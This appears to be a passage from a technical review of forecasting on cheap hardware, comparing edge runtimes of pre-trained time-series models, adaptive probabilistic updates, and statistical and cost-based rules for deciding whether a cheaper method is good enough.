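*Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (Pichler, Podest and colleagues, 2026) measured how well pre-trained time-series models work within these limits. The researchers ran nine model versions on a server GPU, a Raspberry Pi 5 (a single-board computer with 8 GB of memory) and two Beckhoff industrial controllers. The Raspberry Pi and the controllers used only their CPUs.

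All nine models divide a series into patches of 16 to 64 observations. How a model handles a new patch depends on its design.

Chronos-2 processes each patch using later patches as well as earlier ones, so new data change the results for the whole history and the software has to recompute everything. Because the model compares every patch with every other, doubling a long history roughly quadruples the time this takes.

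In Toto and TimesFM-2.5, the calculation for each patch uses only that patch and earlier ones. Old results don't change when a new patch arrives, so the software can cache them and process only the new patch. It still has to compare the new patch with everything in the cache, so the time per patch and the memory grow in proportion to the length of the history.

TiRex and TiRex-2 keep only a running summary of the history, called the state. Its size is fixed, so an update takes the same time after a million observations as after a thousand.

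The difference is very large for long histories. These are the results on the Raspberry Pi after about a million observations:

| Method | Model | Seconds per update | Joules per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | Toto-2.0-22m | 145 | 991 |
| Cache | Toto-2.0-22m | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Fixed-size state | TiRex-2 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

(The times for Toto follow from the measured energy and power.)

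A cache can also fill the memory. On the GPU, the cache grew by 0.67 GB per million observations for Toto-2.0-22m, which has 22 million parameters, and by 6.1 GB for TimesFM-2.5. TimesFM-2.5 ran out of memory on the Raspberry Pi before it reached a million observations.

### From a server to a Raspberry Pi

TiRex-2 took 14 milliseconds to update its forecast on the GPU and about 120 on the Raspberry Pi, or 8.8 times as long. Toto-2.0-22m took 7.6 times as long on the Raspberry Pi, Chronos-2 23 times and Chronos-Bolt 34 times, so a model's speed on a server doesn't reliably predict its speed on a small device. The largest version of Toto, with 2.5 billion parameters, didn't run on the Raspberry Pi because its parameters alone take up more than 9 GB of memory.

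These slowdowns are for a single patch of input, which is too little history for most forecasts. Models without a saved state have to process a longer stretch of recent data for each forecast. To find out how much history is useful, Pichler and colleagues gave each model increasingly long histories from the ten fev-bench tasks with more than 50,000 observations per series.

No model scored better on average when given more history than it was trained on, and most scored much worse. Chronos-2's skill score fell from 47.6% with the latest 2,048 observations to −79% with the full series, far below the seasonal naive baseline. TiRex-2's score fell only from 45.6% to 45.3% with the same change. On these tasks, users of any of the models could therefore discard most of the old data and lose little or no accuracy.

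The next table shows the time for one forecast when each model reprocesses the latest 2,048 observations.

| Model | Skill (%) | Raspberry Pi 5 (ms) | Controller with Atom chip (ms) | Controller with Core i5 chip (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.6 | 4,706 | 1,613 | 478 |
| TiRex-2 | 45.6 | 282 | 695 | 268 |
| Chronos-2-small | 45.3 | 831 | 403 | 96 |
| TiRex | 37.0 | 718 | 972 | 434 |
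| Toto-2.0-22m | 36.3 | 141 | 313 | 100 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 34.8 | 658 | 1,195 | 259 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 31.7 | 1,440 | 2,830 | 886 |

TiRex-2 and Chronos-2-small are about equally accurate, but which one is faster depends on the machine. TiRex-2 takes a third as long as Chronos-2-small on the Raspberry Pi but about three times as long on the Core i5 controller. Toto-1.0, which isn't in the table, took 42 seconds on the Raspberry Pi because it draws 256 scenarios for each forecast instead of calculating quantiles directly.

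Pichler and colleagues conclude that TiRex-2 is the only one of the nine that updates quickly, keeps time and memory constant, and stays accurate on the full history. They work at the university institute and the company, NXAI, that developed TiRex. Their measurements support this, but the extra history didn't improve TiRex-2's forecasts, so staying accurate on it matters less than it seems. TiRex-2's practical advantage is speed. With a saved state, it takes 120 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi instead of 282, and Chronos-2 takes 39 times as long for a slightly better score. Half of the ten tasks are electricity prices from one market each, so the accuracy ranking could change on other data.

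Whether this speed is useful depends on how often data arrive and how many series the device handles. For one meter with a reading every 15 minutes, even Chronos-2 needs only 4.7 seconds, or 0.5% of the time available, so it makes sense to use the most accurate model. A device that forecasts 1,000 meters one after another would need 78 minutes with Chronos-2 and two minutes with TiRex-2.

Extra inputs such as weather forecasts make each forecast slower. Obermeier and colleagues ran Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 on eight cores of a fast desktop processor, with weather and calendar inputs and 2,000 past observations. Chronos-2 typically took 1.4 seconds to forecast the next 96 steps, and TiRex-2 took 1.1. But depending on the dataset, the times ranged from 0.3 to 7.8 seconds for Chronos-2 and from 0.2 to 48 seconds for TiRex-2. Memory use reached 3.3 GB for Chronos-2 and 2.4 GB for TiRex-2. Before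 using many inputs on a small device, it is therefore safer to test the largest case than to rely on times for a single series.

### Energy per forecast and energy per day

Processing one patch of input on the Raspberry Pi took from 0.36 joules with Chronos-2-small to 5.1 joules with TimesFM-2.5. Reprocessing 2,048 observations with Chronos-2 would take roughly 26 joules, assuming a power draw of 5.5 watts.

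These differences often have little effect on the device's total energy use. Suppose the board draws 3 watts while it waits, or 259,200 joules a day. Hourly forecasts with Chronos-2 would add at most 624 joules, about 0.2%. A more efficient model saves a much larger share of the energy if the device forecasts almost continuously or can switch off between forecasts. The ESP32, a cheap microcontroller with built-in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, draws 10 microamps in its deepest sleep mode, or about 33 microwatts at 3.3 volts. For a battery-powered sensor, choosing a chip that draws little power in sleep mode can save far more energy than choosing a faster model.

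### Training on a smart meter

The models in the table above used between 0.86 and 1.86 GB of memory on the Raspberry Pi, but a typical smart meter has less available. In *On-Device Training of PV Power Forecasting Models in a Smart Meter*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mass-produced meter with 984 MB of memory and 478 MB of free storage. The models forecast the output of solar panels 24 hours ahead for six households that share a small village power system. In a remote village with poor communications, a local forecast can help the owner act without waiting for the regional control centre.

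XGBoost took 204 to 268 seconds to train for each household on the meter and less than a second on a desktop computer. The errors were almost the same on both machines, at 8% to 9.5%, because a slower processor changes how long the arithmetic takes but not the result. (These are probably typical errors as a share of the panels' capacity. The printed formula subtracts the error from 1, which would give about 91%.)

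For the second household, a recurrent network took longer to train on the meter than XGBoost and was less accurate. The usual software for training such networks didn't fit in the meter's storage, so Huang and colleagues wrote their own. Training on the full data with the longest input took 7,043 seconds, or 3,074 after they switched from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers. The 32-bit version had an error of 8.77%, while XGBoost reached 8.05% in 213 seconds.

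Retraining XGBoost every hour would take about 6% of the meter's time. A meter with a network connection could avoid this by downloading a model trained elsewhere. Huang and colleagues didn't compare their models with a simple baseline such as yesterday's output, so it isn't clear how much the training improved the forecasts.

### When the simplest forecast wins

That baseline beat a neural network on a much smaller device. In *A Low-Cost IoT Device for Environmental Monitoring and Embedded Solar Forecasting*, Lara Pinal, Das and Schlüter (2026) built a weatherproof sensor box around an ESP32 for about $65. They trained a network with 3,011 parameters on a PC, using 84 days of local data, then copied it to the box, where it takes up 11.8 KB. The box used the past 24 hours of temperature, humidity and light to forecast the voltage of a small solar panel over the next 24 hours.

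Over 28 days in Zapopan, Mexico, the network's average daytime error was 0.298 volts. Repeating the voltage from the same time on the previous day gave an error of 0.214 volts, 28% lower. This forecast requires no training and only 96 stored numbers. It benefited from clear, dry weather that made one day much like the next, and the network would probably compare better in changeable weather. The network also didn't receive past voltages, the most useful information for this task.

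The box adjusts the network's parameters slightly after each day. In a separate test with five differently initialized networks, these adjustments lowered the error every time, by 0.025 volts on average, or about 5%. The networks' errors were about 0.5 volts, so this gain is much smaller than the difference in error between these networks and a forecast that repeats yesterday's values.

Faster hardware can also be unnecessary. In *LAD-BNet*, Lignier (2025) forecast a building's electricity use on a Raspberry Pi 4B with a network of about 245,000 parameters. A plug-in accelerator cut the time per forecast from 150 milliseconds to 18. But forecasts were needed only every ten minutes, so the Raspberry Pi alone was 4,000 times as fast as necessary.

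### Adding probabilities from a table of past errors

The pre-trained models above forecast quantiles or scenarios, but the smart meter, the sensor box and LAD-BNet were set up to produce only point forecasts. A battery owner deciding how much charge to keep overnight mainly needs to know how low tomorrow's solar output might be, and a point forecast doesn't provide that.

All three could add intervals from their own past errors, as in historical simulation. The sensor box should group its errors by hour of the day, because solar forecast errors are always small at dawn but can be large at noon. Twenty-eight days of readings every 15 minutes give 112 errors for each hour. For 14 daylight hours, that is 1,568 numbers, or about 6 KB at four bytes each, and the ESP32 has 520 KB of working memory. Once a day, it could sort each group and save nine quantiles per hour. A probabilistic forecast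 then takes nine additions for each future time step.

Because neighbouring errors are related, 112 of them are enough for a rough 80% interval but not for a 99% one.

Obermeier and colleagues used stored errors to correct the prediction intervals of tree models. The 80% intervals from their XGBoost models typically contained only about 31% of outcomes. They held back the latest 15% of the training data, collected the errors for each quantile and range of forecast horizons, and used them to correct later forecasts. Coverage rose to 78%, and the median scaled CRPS fell by 16%. For random forest, whose original intervals had almost no width, coverage rose from about 1% to 79% and the CRPS fell by 32%. The point forecasts hardly changed for either method. Comparing probabilistic scores without this correction would have greatly understated how well the tree models can perform.

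### Updating a model with each observation

A table of errors and the model behind it both go out of date when conditions change. Refitting them every day solves the problem but repeats almost the same work each time. The alternative is to adjust the existing numbers after each observation, as simple exponential smoothing does with its level.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023), de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues applied the idea to a more detailed model, which forecasts half-hourly electricity demand, minus local wind and solar generation, in 14 regions of Great Britain. The model adds up separate effects of temperature, time of day, wind and other inputs. They fitted the shape of each effect once, on data up to the end of 2018, then used a Kalman filter to adjust its size as new data arrived.

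For a model with a single effect *f*, the filter keeps a multiplier θ and a measure *P* of how uncertain that multiplier is. After each outcome *y*, it calculates

$$K = \frac{Pf}{f^2P+\sigma^2}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + K\,(y-\theta f), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-Kf)\,P + Q$$

Here σ² is the variance of the random noise in demand, and *Q* is how much the true multiplier tends to drift between observations. Suppose *f* is 100 megawatts, θ is 1, *P* is 0.0025 and σ² is 25. The forecast is then 100 megawatts. If actual demand is 110, *K* is 0.005, so θ rises to 1.05 and the next forecast for the same conditions is 105. The forecast moves only halfway to actual demand because the miss could equally be noise or a real change. If *Q* is zero, *P* keeps shrinking and the model gradually stops adapting.

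The margins around the forecast can adapt by an even simpler rule. For the quantile at level τ, with a step size *a*:

- if the outcome is above the quantile, raise the quantile's margin by *a*τ
- if it is below, lower the margin by *a*(1 − τ).

With a step of 10, the 90% margin rises by 9 after an outcome above the quantile and falls by 1 after an outcome below it. The rises and falls cancel out when one outcome in ten is above the quantile. This rule follows from the pinball loss. Each update takes one comparison and one addition. De Vilmarest and colleagues used a version in which the margin also depends on weather and time of day.

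| Great Britain | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Point error** | | | |
| Fitted once | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.635 |
| Refitted every day | 0.338 | 0.370 | 0.377 |
| Kalman filter | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.332 |
| **Approximate CRPS** | | | |
| Fitted once | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Kalman filter, fixed margins | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.217 |
| Model fitted once, updated margins | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.216 |
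| Both updated | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.209 |

Both scores are relative to a constant forecast of the average, and lower is better.

The Kalman filter's point error was 4% lower than that of daily refitting in 2019 and about 12% lower in 2021, and the filter needed much less computing. (The paper's text gives 8% for 2021, which doesn't match its table.) Daily refitting over the three years required 1,096 fits. One pass of the filter over all the data takes less computing than a single fit, although estimating *Q* and σ² beforehand takes more. The filter was probably more accurate because it gives recent data more weight, whereas each daily refit used all the data since 2014. Refitting on recent data alone might have narrowed the gap.

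The updated margins worked well by themselves, which is the most useful result for a small device. In 2021, with a model not refitted since 2018, they cut the CRPS from 0.454 to 0.216. Adding the Kalman filter lowered it only to 0.209. The margins can correct a forecast that has become consistently too high, because all the quantiles then move down together.

Updating only the point forecast can make a probabilistic forecast much less accurate than updating its margins too. For daily demand in seven US cities in 2021, the Kalman filter had a CRPS of 0.391 with fixed margins and 0.094 when the margins also adapted (lower is better).

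Accuracy depends heavily on the step size. In the US cities, the best single step size gave a CRPS of 0.109 in 2021, while a step size 100 times as large gave 1.75, worse than always forecasting the average. De Vilmarest and colleagues avoided having to choose one by running nine step sizes side by side and giving more weight to those that had worked best so far. This gave a CRPS of 0.097, better than any single step size.

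The method is less suitable for extreme quantiles. Britain's grid operator keeps enough reserve power for all but about four hours a year, so there would be very few misses to use in setting such a margin. The quantile regressions in this study went no higher than 97.5%.

### Running weather forecasts in Malawi

Malawi's national weather service faces many of the same limits on a larger scale. It can't afford a supercomputer, even though the country depends heavily on farming and is exposed to droughts, floods and tropical cyclones. MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* explains that learned weather models come mostly from countries that already have strong technical capacity.

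ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) describes a software package that runs such models on a desktop-like machine. ECMWF and the Norwegian weather service, MET Norway, are testing it with Malawi's weather service. The package includes small models that run on a laptop and the models that weather services use every day. Malawi's forecasters run a version of MET Norway's Bris model adjusted for Africa. Bris builds on ECMWF's learned model, AIFS. The forecasters can also make their own maps and other products from the results.

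Much of the computing still takes place on supercomputers elsewhere, which produce the analysis that each forecast starts from and which developers need to train the models. Running the model locally gives Malawi's weather service control over which model it uses and what it produces, but the service still needs an internet connection and ECMWF's free data for every new forecast.

The Malawi version of Bris runs in two minutes on a large share of an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, according to a presentation at an ECMWF workshop. That doesn't show how long it would take on a desktop machine. Probabilities would need more computing. If each ensemble member took two minutes, running 50 one after another would take 100 minutes even on that GPU. Carton de Wiart, Cook and colleagues describe the package as suitable for small models on a desktop and for full ensembles on high-performance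 computers.

A weather service can also rent a GPU instead of buying one. ICPAC's *ECMWF AIFS Ensemble Forecasting with GPU Cloud Computing* (2025) describes how an East African climate centre runs a 50-member ensemble up to 33 days ahead. The centre downloads and prepares the starting data on ordinary processors, rents a GPU only while the model runs, and shuts it down once the results are saved. Ordinary processors then convert the forecasts to a coarser grid and calculate probabilities for five ranges. Renting depends even more on a good internet connection.

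It is not yet clear how accurate the Malawi forecasts are. The World Meteorological Organization's factsheet *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026) gives a budget of 245,000 Swiss francs for the year to June 2026 and lists better accuracy among the project's outputs. ECMWF's account from November 2026 contains no accuracy results. In it, MET Norway's project manager calls the model "good enough for this pilot" and expects further adjustments. Malawi's weather service has been evaluating the system in its daily work since October 2025, according to ECMWF's *Democratizing Weather Forecasting in Least Developed Countries through AI-Based Weather Prediction*.

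The most useful baseline for that evaluation would be the forecasts that ECMWF publishes for free, since Malawi could download those instead of running a model. Both sets of forecasts should first be statistically corrected using data from Malawi's own weather stations, which a desktop computer could easily do. If the local model still had a better CRPS for rain and wind, the extra computing would be improving the forecasts.

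## How to decide whether a cheaper method is good enough

Malawi's weather service has to judge whether its own model improves on ECMWF's free forecasts by enough to justify running it. Anyone choosing between two forecasting methods faces the same kind of question, and can answer it in four steps:

1. Drop any method that can't meet the limits on time, memory or energy.
2. Score a very simple method on the same data.
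3. Test how large the difference in accuracy between the remaining methods could be.
4. Convert the difference into money and compare it with the extra cost.

The first two steps take little work and sometimes settle the matter.

### Hard limits and a simple baseline

A method that can't meet a hard limit is useless, however accurate it is. Chronos-2 would need 78 minutes to forecast 1,000 meters on a Raspberry Pi, so it can't keep up with readings that arrive every 15 minutes. A check of whether a method meets the limit should use the largest run, not the typical one, and leave room for growth. A nightly run that fills 90% of the available time will miss its deadline once the number of series has grown by more than 11%.

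The baseline should take almost no computing. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, tested six simple ways to forecast the quantiles of Walmart's sales. One just took the quantiles of a product's past sales on the same weekday. For single products in single stores, it had a lower scaled pinball loss (0.310) than a fitted Poisson distribution (0.360) and was competitive with the 50 best entries. It did poorly on store totals and other aggregates, so users should score a baseline at the level where they make the decision. Kolassa also notes that Walmart relies little on promotions, which makes its sales easier for simple methods to forecast than those of most retailers.

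If the baseline isn't good enough, it helps to add complexity one step at a time and stop when a step improves the forecasts too little. In the ARIMA tests by Petropoulos and colleagues, for example, most of the improvement in point forecasts came from the first step, from order 1 to order 2.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose two methods remain. For each forecast, let *d* be the cheaper method's loss minus the expensive method's loss. The usual check, the Diebold–Mariano test, assumes that the average of *d* is zero and looks for strong evidence against this. With little data, strong evidence is unlikely even when one method is much worse. Two hypothetical tests show the problem:

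| | One-month test | Three-year test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss of the cheaper method | 2% | 0.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | −4% to 8% | 0.2% to 1.0% |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Upper limit (one-sided, 95%) | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| Within a 2% margin? | Not shown | Yes |

The three-year test supports switching to the cheaper method because the difference it found, though statistically significant, is probably too small to matter. The one-month test does not support switching. It found no significant difference, but the cheaper method could still be 7% worse.

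A non-inferiority test makes this reasoning formal. The user chooses a margin δ, the smallest increase in loss that would matter, and starts by assuming that the cheaper method is at least that much worse:

$$H_0: E[d] \ge \delta \qquad\qquad H_1: E[d] < \delta$$

With *d̄* for the average difference and *s* for its standard error, the data reject H₀ at the 5% level if

$$\bar d + 1.645\,s < \delta$$

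*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes using this non-inferiority test when a new model is cheaper or simpler than the existing one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) distinguishes it from an equivalence test, which also checks that the new method isn't better by more than the margin. Someone who wants to save computing needs only the non-inferiority test, because greater accuracy does no harm.

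The user has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one that the cheaper method passes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 percentage points of accuracy, the smallest difference that its 2,000 test items could reliably show, and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes do serious harm. A margin based on how much harm errors would cause the user is better, because that harm doesn't depend on the size of the test.

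### How much data the test contains

The number of independent observations is easy to overstate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and counts them as a million observations, although they all share the same random conditions. Retail data have the same problem. Walmart's 30,490 series over 28 days contain about 854,000 daily sales figures, but a holiday or a heatwave affects many products at once. Averaging the differences across all products for each day is safer and leaves 28 observations.

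Those 28 days aren't fully independent either. If each day's difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with each further day, the standard error is about 1.7 times what the simple formula gives. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes software for the Diebold–Mariano test, lists eight versions that handle this correlation differently. The choice affects how reliable the test is in small samples.

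These corrections can make a test much longer. Suppose two methods are equally good, the daily difference in loss has a standard deviation of 2% of the loss, and the margin is 0.5%. The cheaper method then needs about 100 days for an 80% chance of passing if the days are independent, and about 300 with the correlation above.

If you try many methods, the best one can look better purely by luck, just as when you try many settings. *Forecasting* (2020) describes tests by White and Hansen that allow for this. A simpler solution is to choose the best method on one period and test it on the next.

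### Testing the part of the distribution that matters

Suppose demand follows a normal distribution, and a method gets the mean right but predicts only half the true spread. Its loss at the median is the lowest possible, while its CRPS is 8% above the lowest possible value. Its loss is 10% above the minimum at the 80% quantile and about twice the minimum at the 98% quantile. A hospital that keeps enough of a medicine to meet demand 98% of the time could accept this method because of its low loss at the median, and then run out far too often.

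The test should use the loss for the quantile or probability that the decision depends on. Krishnamachari recommends choosing one main measure before the experiment. This is especially important for probabilistic forecasts, because Besher and colleagues found that a different model can be best on each of calibration, sharpness, accuracy and computing time.

### What a better stock forecast is worth

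For stock decisions, the pinball loss converts directly into money. Suppose a shop loses *a* dollars for each unit of demand it can't meet and *b* dollars for each unit left over. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. With stock *q* and demand *y*, the cost is

$$\text{cost} = \begin{cases} a\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ b\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

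Dividing both lines by *a* + *b* gives the pinball loss at the level τ = *a*/(*a* + *b*), because 1 − τ = *b*/(*a* + *b*). So the expected cost is

$$E[\text{cost}] = (a+b)\,E[L_\tau(q,y)], \qquad \tau = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

*Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) uses the same relationship, with the two costs scaled to sum to 1. The expected cost is lowest when the shop stocks the τ quantile of demand.

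If a shortage costs a shop $4 a unit and a surplus costs $1 a unit, the shop should stock the 80% quantile of forecast demand, and each unit of pinball loss at that quantile costs $5. For example, if the shop has 117 units and customers want 130, the pinball loss is 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 and the cost is 10.4 × $5 = $52.

A fall of 0.01 units in the average loss is then worth 5 cents per product per day. The LightGBM combination in the Walmart test took 0.7 seconds per series, which costs about a thousandth of a cent at $0.05 per CPU-hour. The gain would be worth about 5,000 times the computing cost. Walmart's estimated bill of millions of dollars a year for daily forecasts is large only because it covers a billion series. If a gain in accuracy is real and the shop acts on it, computing cost is rarely a good reason to forgo it.

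However, 0.01 units can be a large improvement for a product that sells slowly. If it sells one unit every two days on average and customers arrive independently, the lowest possible loss at the 80% quantile is about 0.21 units, so a reduction of 0.01 would be about 5% of that.

Small errors in the stock level also cost little. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) derives the extra cost of stocking *q* instead of the best level *q*\*. With *F* for the true cumulative distribution of demand, it is

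$$\text{extra cost} = (a+b)\int_{q^*}^{q}\big(F(z)-\tau\big)\,dz$$

For a smooth distribution, *F*(*z*) − τ is zero at the best stock level and grows with the distance from it, so the extra cost is roughly proportional to the square of the error. If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the lowest cost is about $28 a day. Stocking two units too many adds 14 cents, and stocking ten too many adds $3.

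### Why gains can disappear before they reach the shelf

The calculation above assumes that the shop can order any quantity every day. Kolassa argues that better forecasts change retail stock levels surprisingly little, partly because shops order in packs. Suppose a shop sells three units of a product in a week. A forecast of four is better than one of six, but if the product comes in packs of eight and the shelf is empty, the shop orders one pack either way. If it already has six units, it orders nothing either way. At one European retailer, only 18% of 929 products had a pack size of one, and the most common size was 12. Depending on the method, up to 90% of the 97.5% quantile forecasts for Walmart's products were six units or fewer.

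Some of the gain from a better forecast may remain when a shop orders in packs. If the forecast lowers the target stock by one unit, a shop that orders in packs of eight will change its order only about one time in eight, but it will then order eight units fewer. Kolassa doesn't estimate how much of the gain remains. Accuracy matters more during promotions, when sales can be much larger than a pack.

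Simulations also show that the most accurate method doesn't always lead to the lowest inventory costs. Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, simulated demand for truck parts in 48 scenarios and fed the forecasts of seven methods into an ordering system. XGBoost's average absolute error was 17% lower than that of Croston's method, a simple formula that separately forecasts the size of demands and the time between them. But inventory costs were 11% higher with XGBoost. Random forest had the same absolute error as XGBoost, but its costs were only about 1% higher than Croston's.

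The choice of score probably explains part of this result. Fukuhara and colleagues tuned the methods to minimize absolute error, which favours forecasts of zero for rarely needed parts, as it does for slow-selling products. But the ordering system also had to avoid shortages. A method tuned on pinball loss at the right quantile might have done better.

*Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) reports stock simulations on the M5 data using quantile forecasts. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales, or more. When lost sales cost more, as in the example with $4 and $1, the most accurate method may not be the best choice, especially for slow sellers and for shops that review their stock often and get quick deliveries.

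A retailer can measure what remains of a gain by running both methods' past forecasts through its actual ordering rules, pack sizes and delivery days. It can then apply the non-inferiority test to the difference in dollars. This would also show which products are worth the effort. Johann Robette found in a simulation that much of the work on improving forecasts was wasted, according to Foresight, a journal for practising forecasters. Robette and Alexandre Warembourg now suggest ways to identify the series for which a better forecast is most likely to add business value.

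### Yes-or-no decisions

Other users, like the site operator in the flood example, have to decide whether to protect something. The cost-loss model generalizes that example. If protection costs *C* and the event costs *L* without protection, protection is worthwhile when the event's probability is above *C*/*L*, the cost-loss ratio.

Suppose a fruit grower can run sprinklers for $1,000 a night to prevent $10,000 of frost damage. The grower should run them whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. Raising a forecast from 8% to 12% therefore changes the decision, but raising it from 30% to 40% does not, even if it improves the Brier score.

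The value of a better forecast depends on how often it changes a decision in a way that prevents a loss. Suppose a season has ten frosts, and a grower runs the sprinklers on 20 nights whichever method supplies the forecasts. With the cheaper method, those nights include eight of the frosts, and the season costs $20,000 for sprinklers and $20,000 in damage from the other two. With the expensive method, they include nine, which halves the damage and lowers the total from $40,000 to $30,000. The expensive method is therefore worth up to $10,000 more per season to the grower.

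*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that users can apply the same rule to a quantile. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 10% should act if the 90% quantile of rainfall is above the level that causes damage. Both versions of the rule require calibrated forecasts. If frost occurs on 20% of the nights with an 8% forecast, the grower should run the sprinklers on those nights too. Correcting the forecasts with past data would fix this.

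The Brier score is a poor guide for users with very low cost-loss ratios. If users' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average expense, as a share of the loss *L*, is half the Brier score plus a constant. A user with a ratio of 1% has very little influence on that average, and small ensembles also give unreliable probabilities for such a user.

### A rule that includes the cost

The general rule is to pay for the expensive method only if it lowers the expected loss by more than it adds in cost, with both in the same units:

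$$V\,(\text{loss}_{\text{cheap}} - \text{loss}_{\text{expensive}}) > \text{cost}_{\text{expensive}} - \text{cost}_{\text{cheap}}$$

*V* is the value of one unit of loss, which is *a* + *b* in the stock example. Liang and colleagues state an equivalent rule in the appendix to their paper on TTC4TS.

The cost should include staff as well as computing. Suppose the expensive method requires one more specialist, at $150,000 a year. For a chain that makes daily forecasts for 100,000 combinations of product and store, this adds 0.4 cents to each forecast. For a shop that forecasts 1,000 products daily, it adds 41 cents.

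The margin for the non-inferiority test is the extra cost divided by *V*. At $5 per unit of loss, the margin is 0.0008 units for the chain and 0.08 units for the shop. For the product that sells one unit every two days, these margins are about 0.4% and 40% of the lowest possible loss. The shop can therefore choose the cheaper method after a short test, but the chain needs a long one.

If the only extra cost were for 0.7 seconds of computing, the margin would be about two millionths of a unit. No realistic test could show that two methods are that close. The user should then choose the method with the lower estimated loss, provided it meets the hard limits.

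### Using the expensive method for some series

Users can also run the method that needs more computing only on the series where it is likely to help. *The Complexity Router* (Soni, Guduguntla and Das, 2026) tested this with pre-trained models. Similar software for language models sends easy questions to a cheaper model. The paper describes two earlier methods that use features of each series, such as trend or seasonality. FFORMS uses them to pick one forecasting method. FFORMA uses them to set weights for combining all the methods, so it has to run every one, which takes too much computing if one of them is a large neural network.

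The Complexity Router calculates four features from a series' history before running any forecasting model:

- **Spectral entropy** is low if a few regular cycles account for most of the variation.
- **The coefficient of variation** is the standard deviation divided by the mean.
- **Seasonal autocorrelation** is the correlation between each value and the value one season earlier.
- **Trend strength** measures how closely a straight line fits the series.

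The main test used 4,227 daily series from the M4 competition and forecast 14 days ahead. Soni and colleagues used 40% of the series to choose the models and set the thresholds. They chose Chronos as the pre-trained model and DLinear, a small linear model, as the one that needs less computing. For each feature, they set the threshold at the level where Chronos began to beat DLinear on more than 60% of series. The thresholds were 0.398 for spectral entropy, 0.407 for the coefficient of variation and 0.994 for seasonal autocorrelation. They expected Chronos to do better on series with weak trends, but it didn't, so they left trend strength out.

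The table shows the results on the other 60% of the series.

| Rule | Share sent to Chronos | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear for every series | 0% | 1.233 |
| Chronos for every series | 100% | 1.206 |
| Random choice | 31.6% | 1.225 |
| Seasonal autocorrelation alone | 19.1% | 1.183 |
| At least one threshold passed | 31.6% | 1.179 |
| At least two thresholds passed | 23.9% | 1.195 |
| Logistic regression on all four features | 51.6% | 1.172 |
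| Best choice with hindsight | 31.6% | 1.072 |

Sending a series to Chronos only if it passed at least one threshold avoided 68% of the Chronos runs and lowered the error by 2.2% compared with using Chronos for every series. Soni and colleagues then divided the series in 100 other random ways, and this rule beat Chronos alone every time. Using both models can beat using either alone because each was better on about half of the series.

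The features are still a weak guide to individual series. Chronos was better on 61% of the series the rule assigned to it, but also on 45% of those assigned to DLinear. Stricter rules were less reliable, as a rule requiring two thresholds beat Chronos alone in only 63 of the 100 divisions, and one requiring three did so in 25.

The results were less clear when Soni and colleagues added 862 traffic sensors, for which TimesFM-2.5 was far more accurate than DLinear. The one-threshold rule sent every sensor to TimesFM-2.5. The rule's overall error was 0.5% lower than when pre-trained models were used for every series, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring all four conditions raised the error by 5.5%. Logistic regression sent the same share of series to the pre-trained models as the one-threshold rule but was more accurate, with a MASE of 1.059 compared with 1.081.

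The saving in computing depends on how much slower the pre-trained model is. Calculating the features takes about 0.9 milliseconds per series, seven times as long as a DLinear forecast. If the router sends a share *r* of the series to the pre-trained model, it saves computing only when one run of that model costs more than

$$1 + \frac{7}{1-r} \approx 11$$

times as much as a run of DLinear, with *r* at about 31%. Chronos was far above this limit in the tests, at 0.6 series per second on a GPU. At that speed, a million series would take 463 GPU-hours with Chronos alone and 146 with the router, which could decide whether a nightly run finishes on time. But pre-trained models can run much faster in batches. TiRex took about 2 milliseconds per series on fev-bench, roughly 15 times as long as DLinear took here on different hardware. At that ratio, the router would save only about 17% of the computing.

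The evidence that the router improves accuracy comes mostly from one dataset, with one forecast date per series. Chronos received only 30 days of history, which may have made it less accurate. Two training runs of DLinear on the traffic data differed by about 0.05, which is more than the 0.027 gap between Chronos and DLinear, so retraining DLinear could change which series benefit from Chronos.

Soni and colleagues scored only point forecasts. A shop that stocks up to the 80% quantile would have to reset the thresholds using the pinball loss at that quantile. It should also account for each product's value, which Soni and colleagues leave for future work. If one unit of loss costs $50 for one product and $5 for another, the expensive model needs to reduce the loss only a tenth as much to be worth using for the first product.
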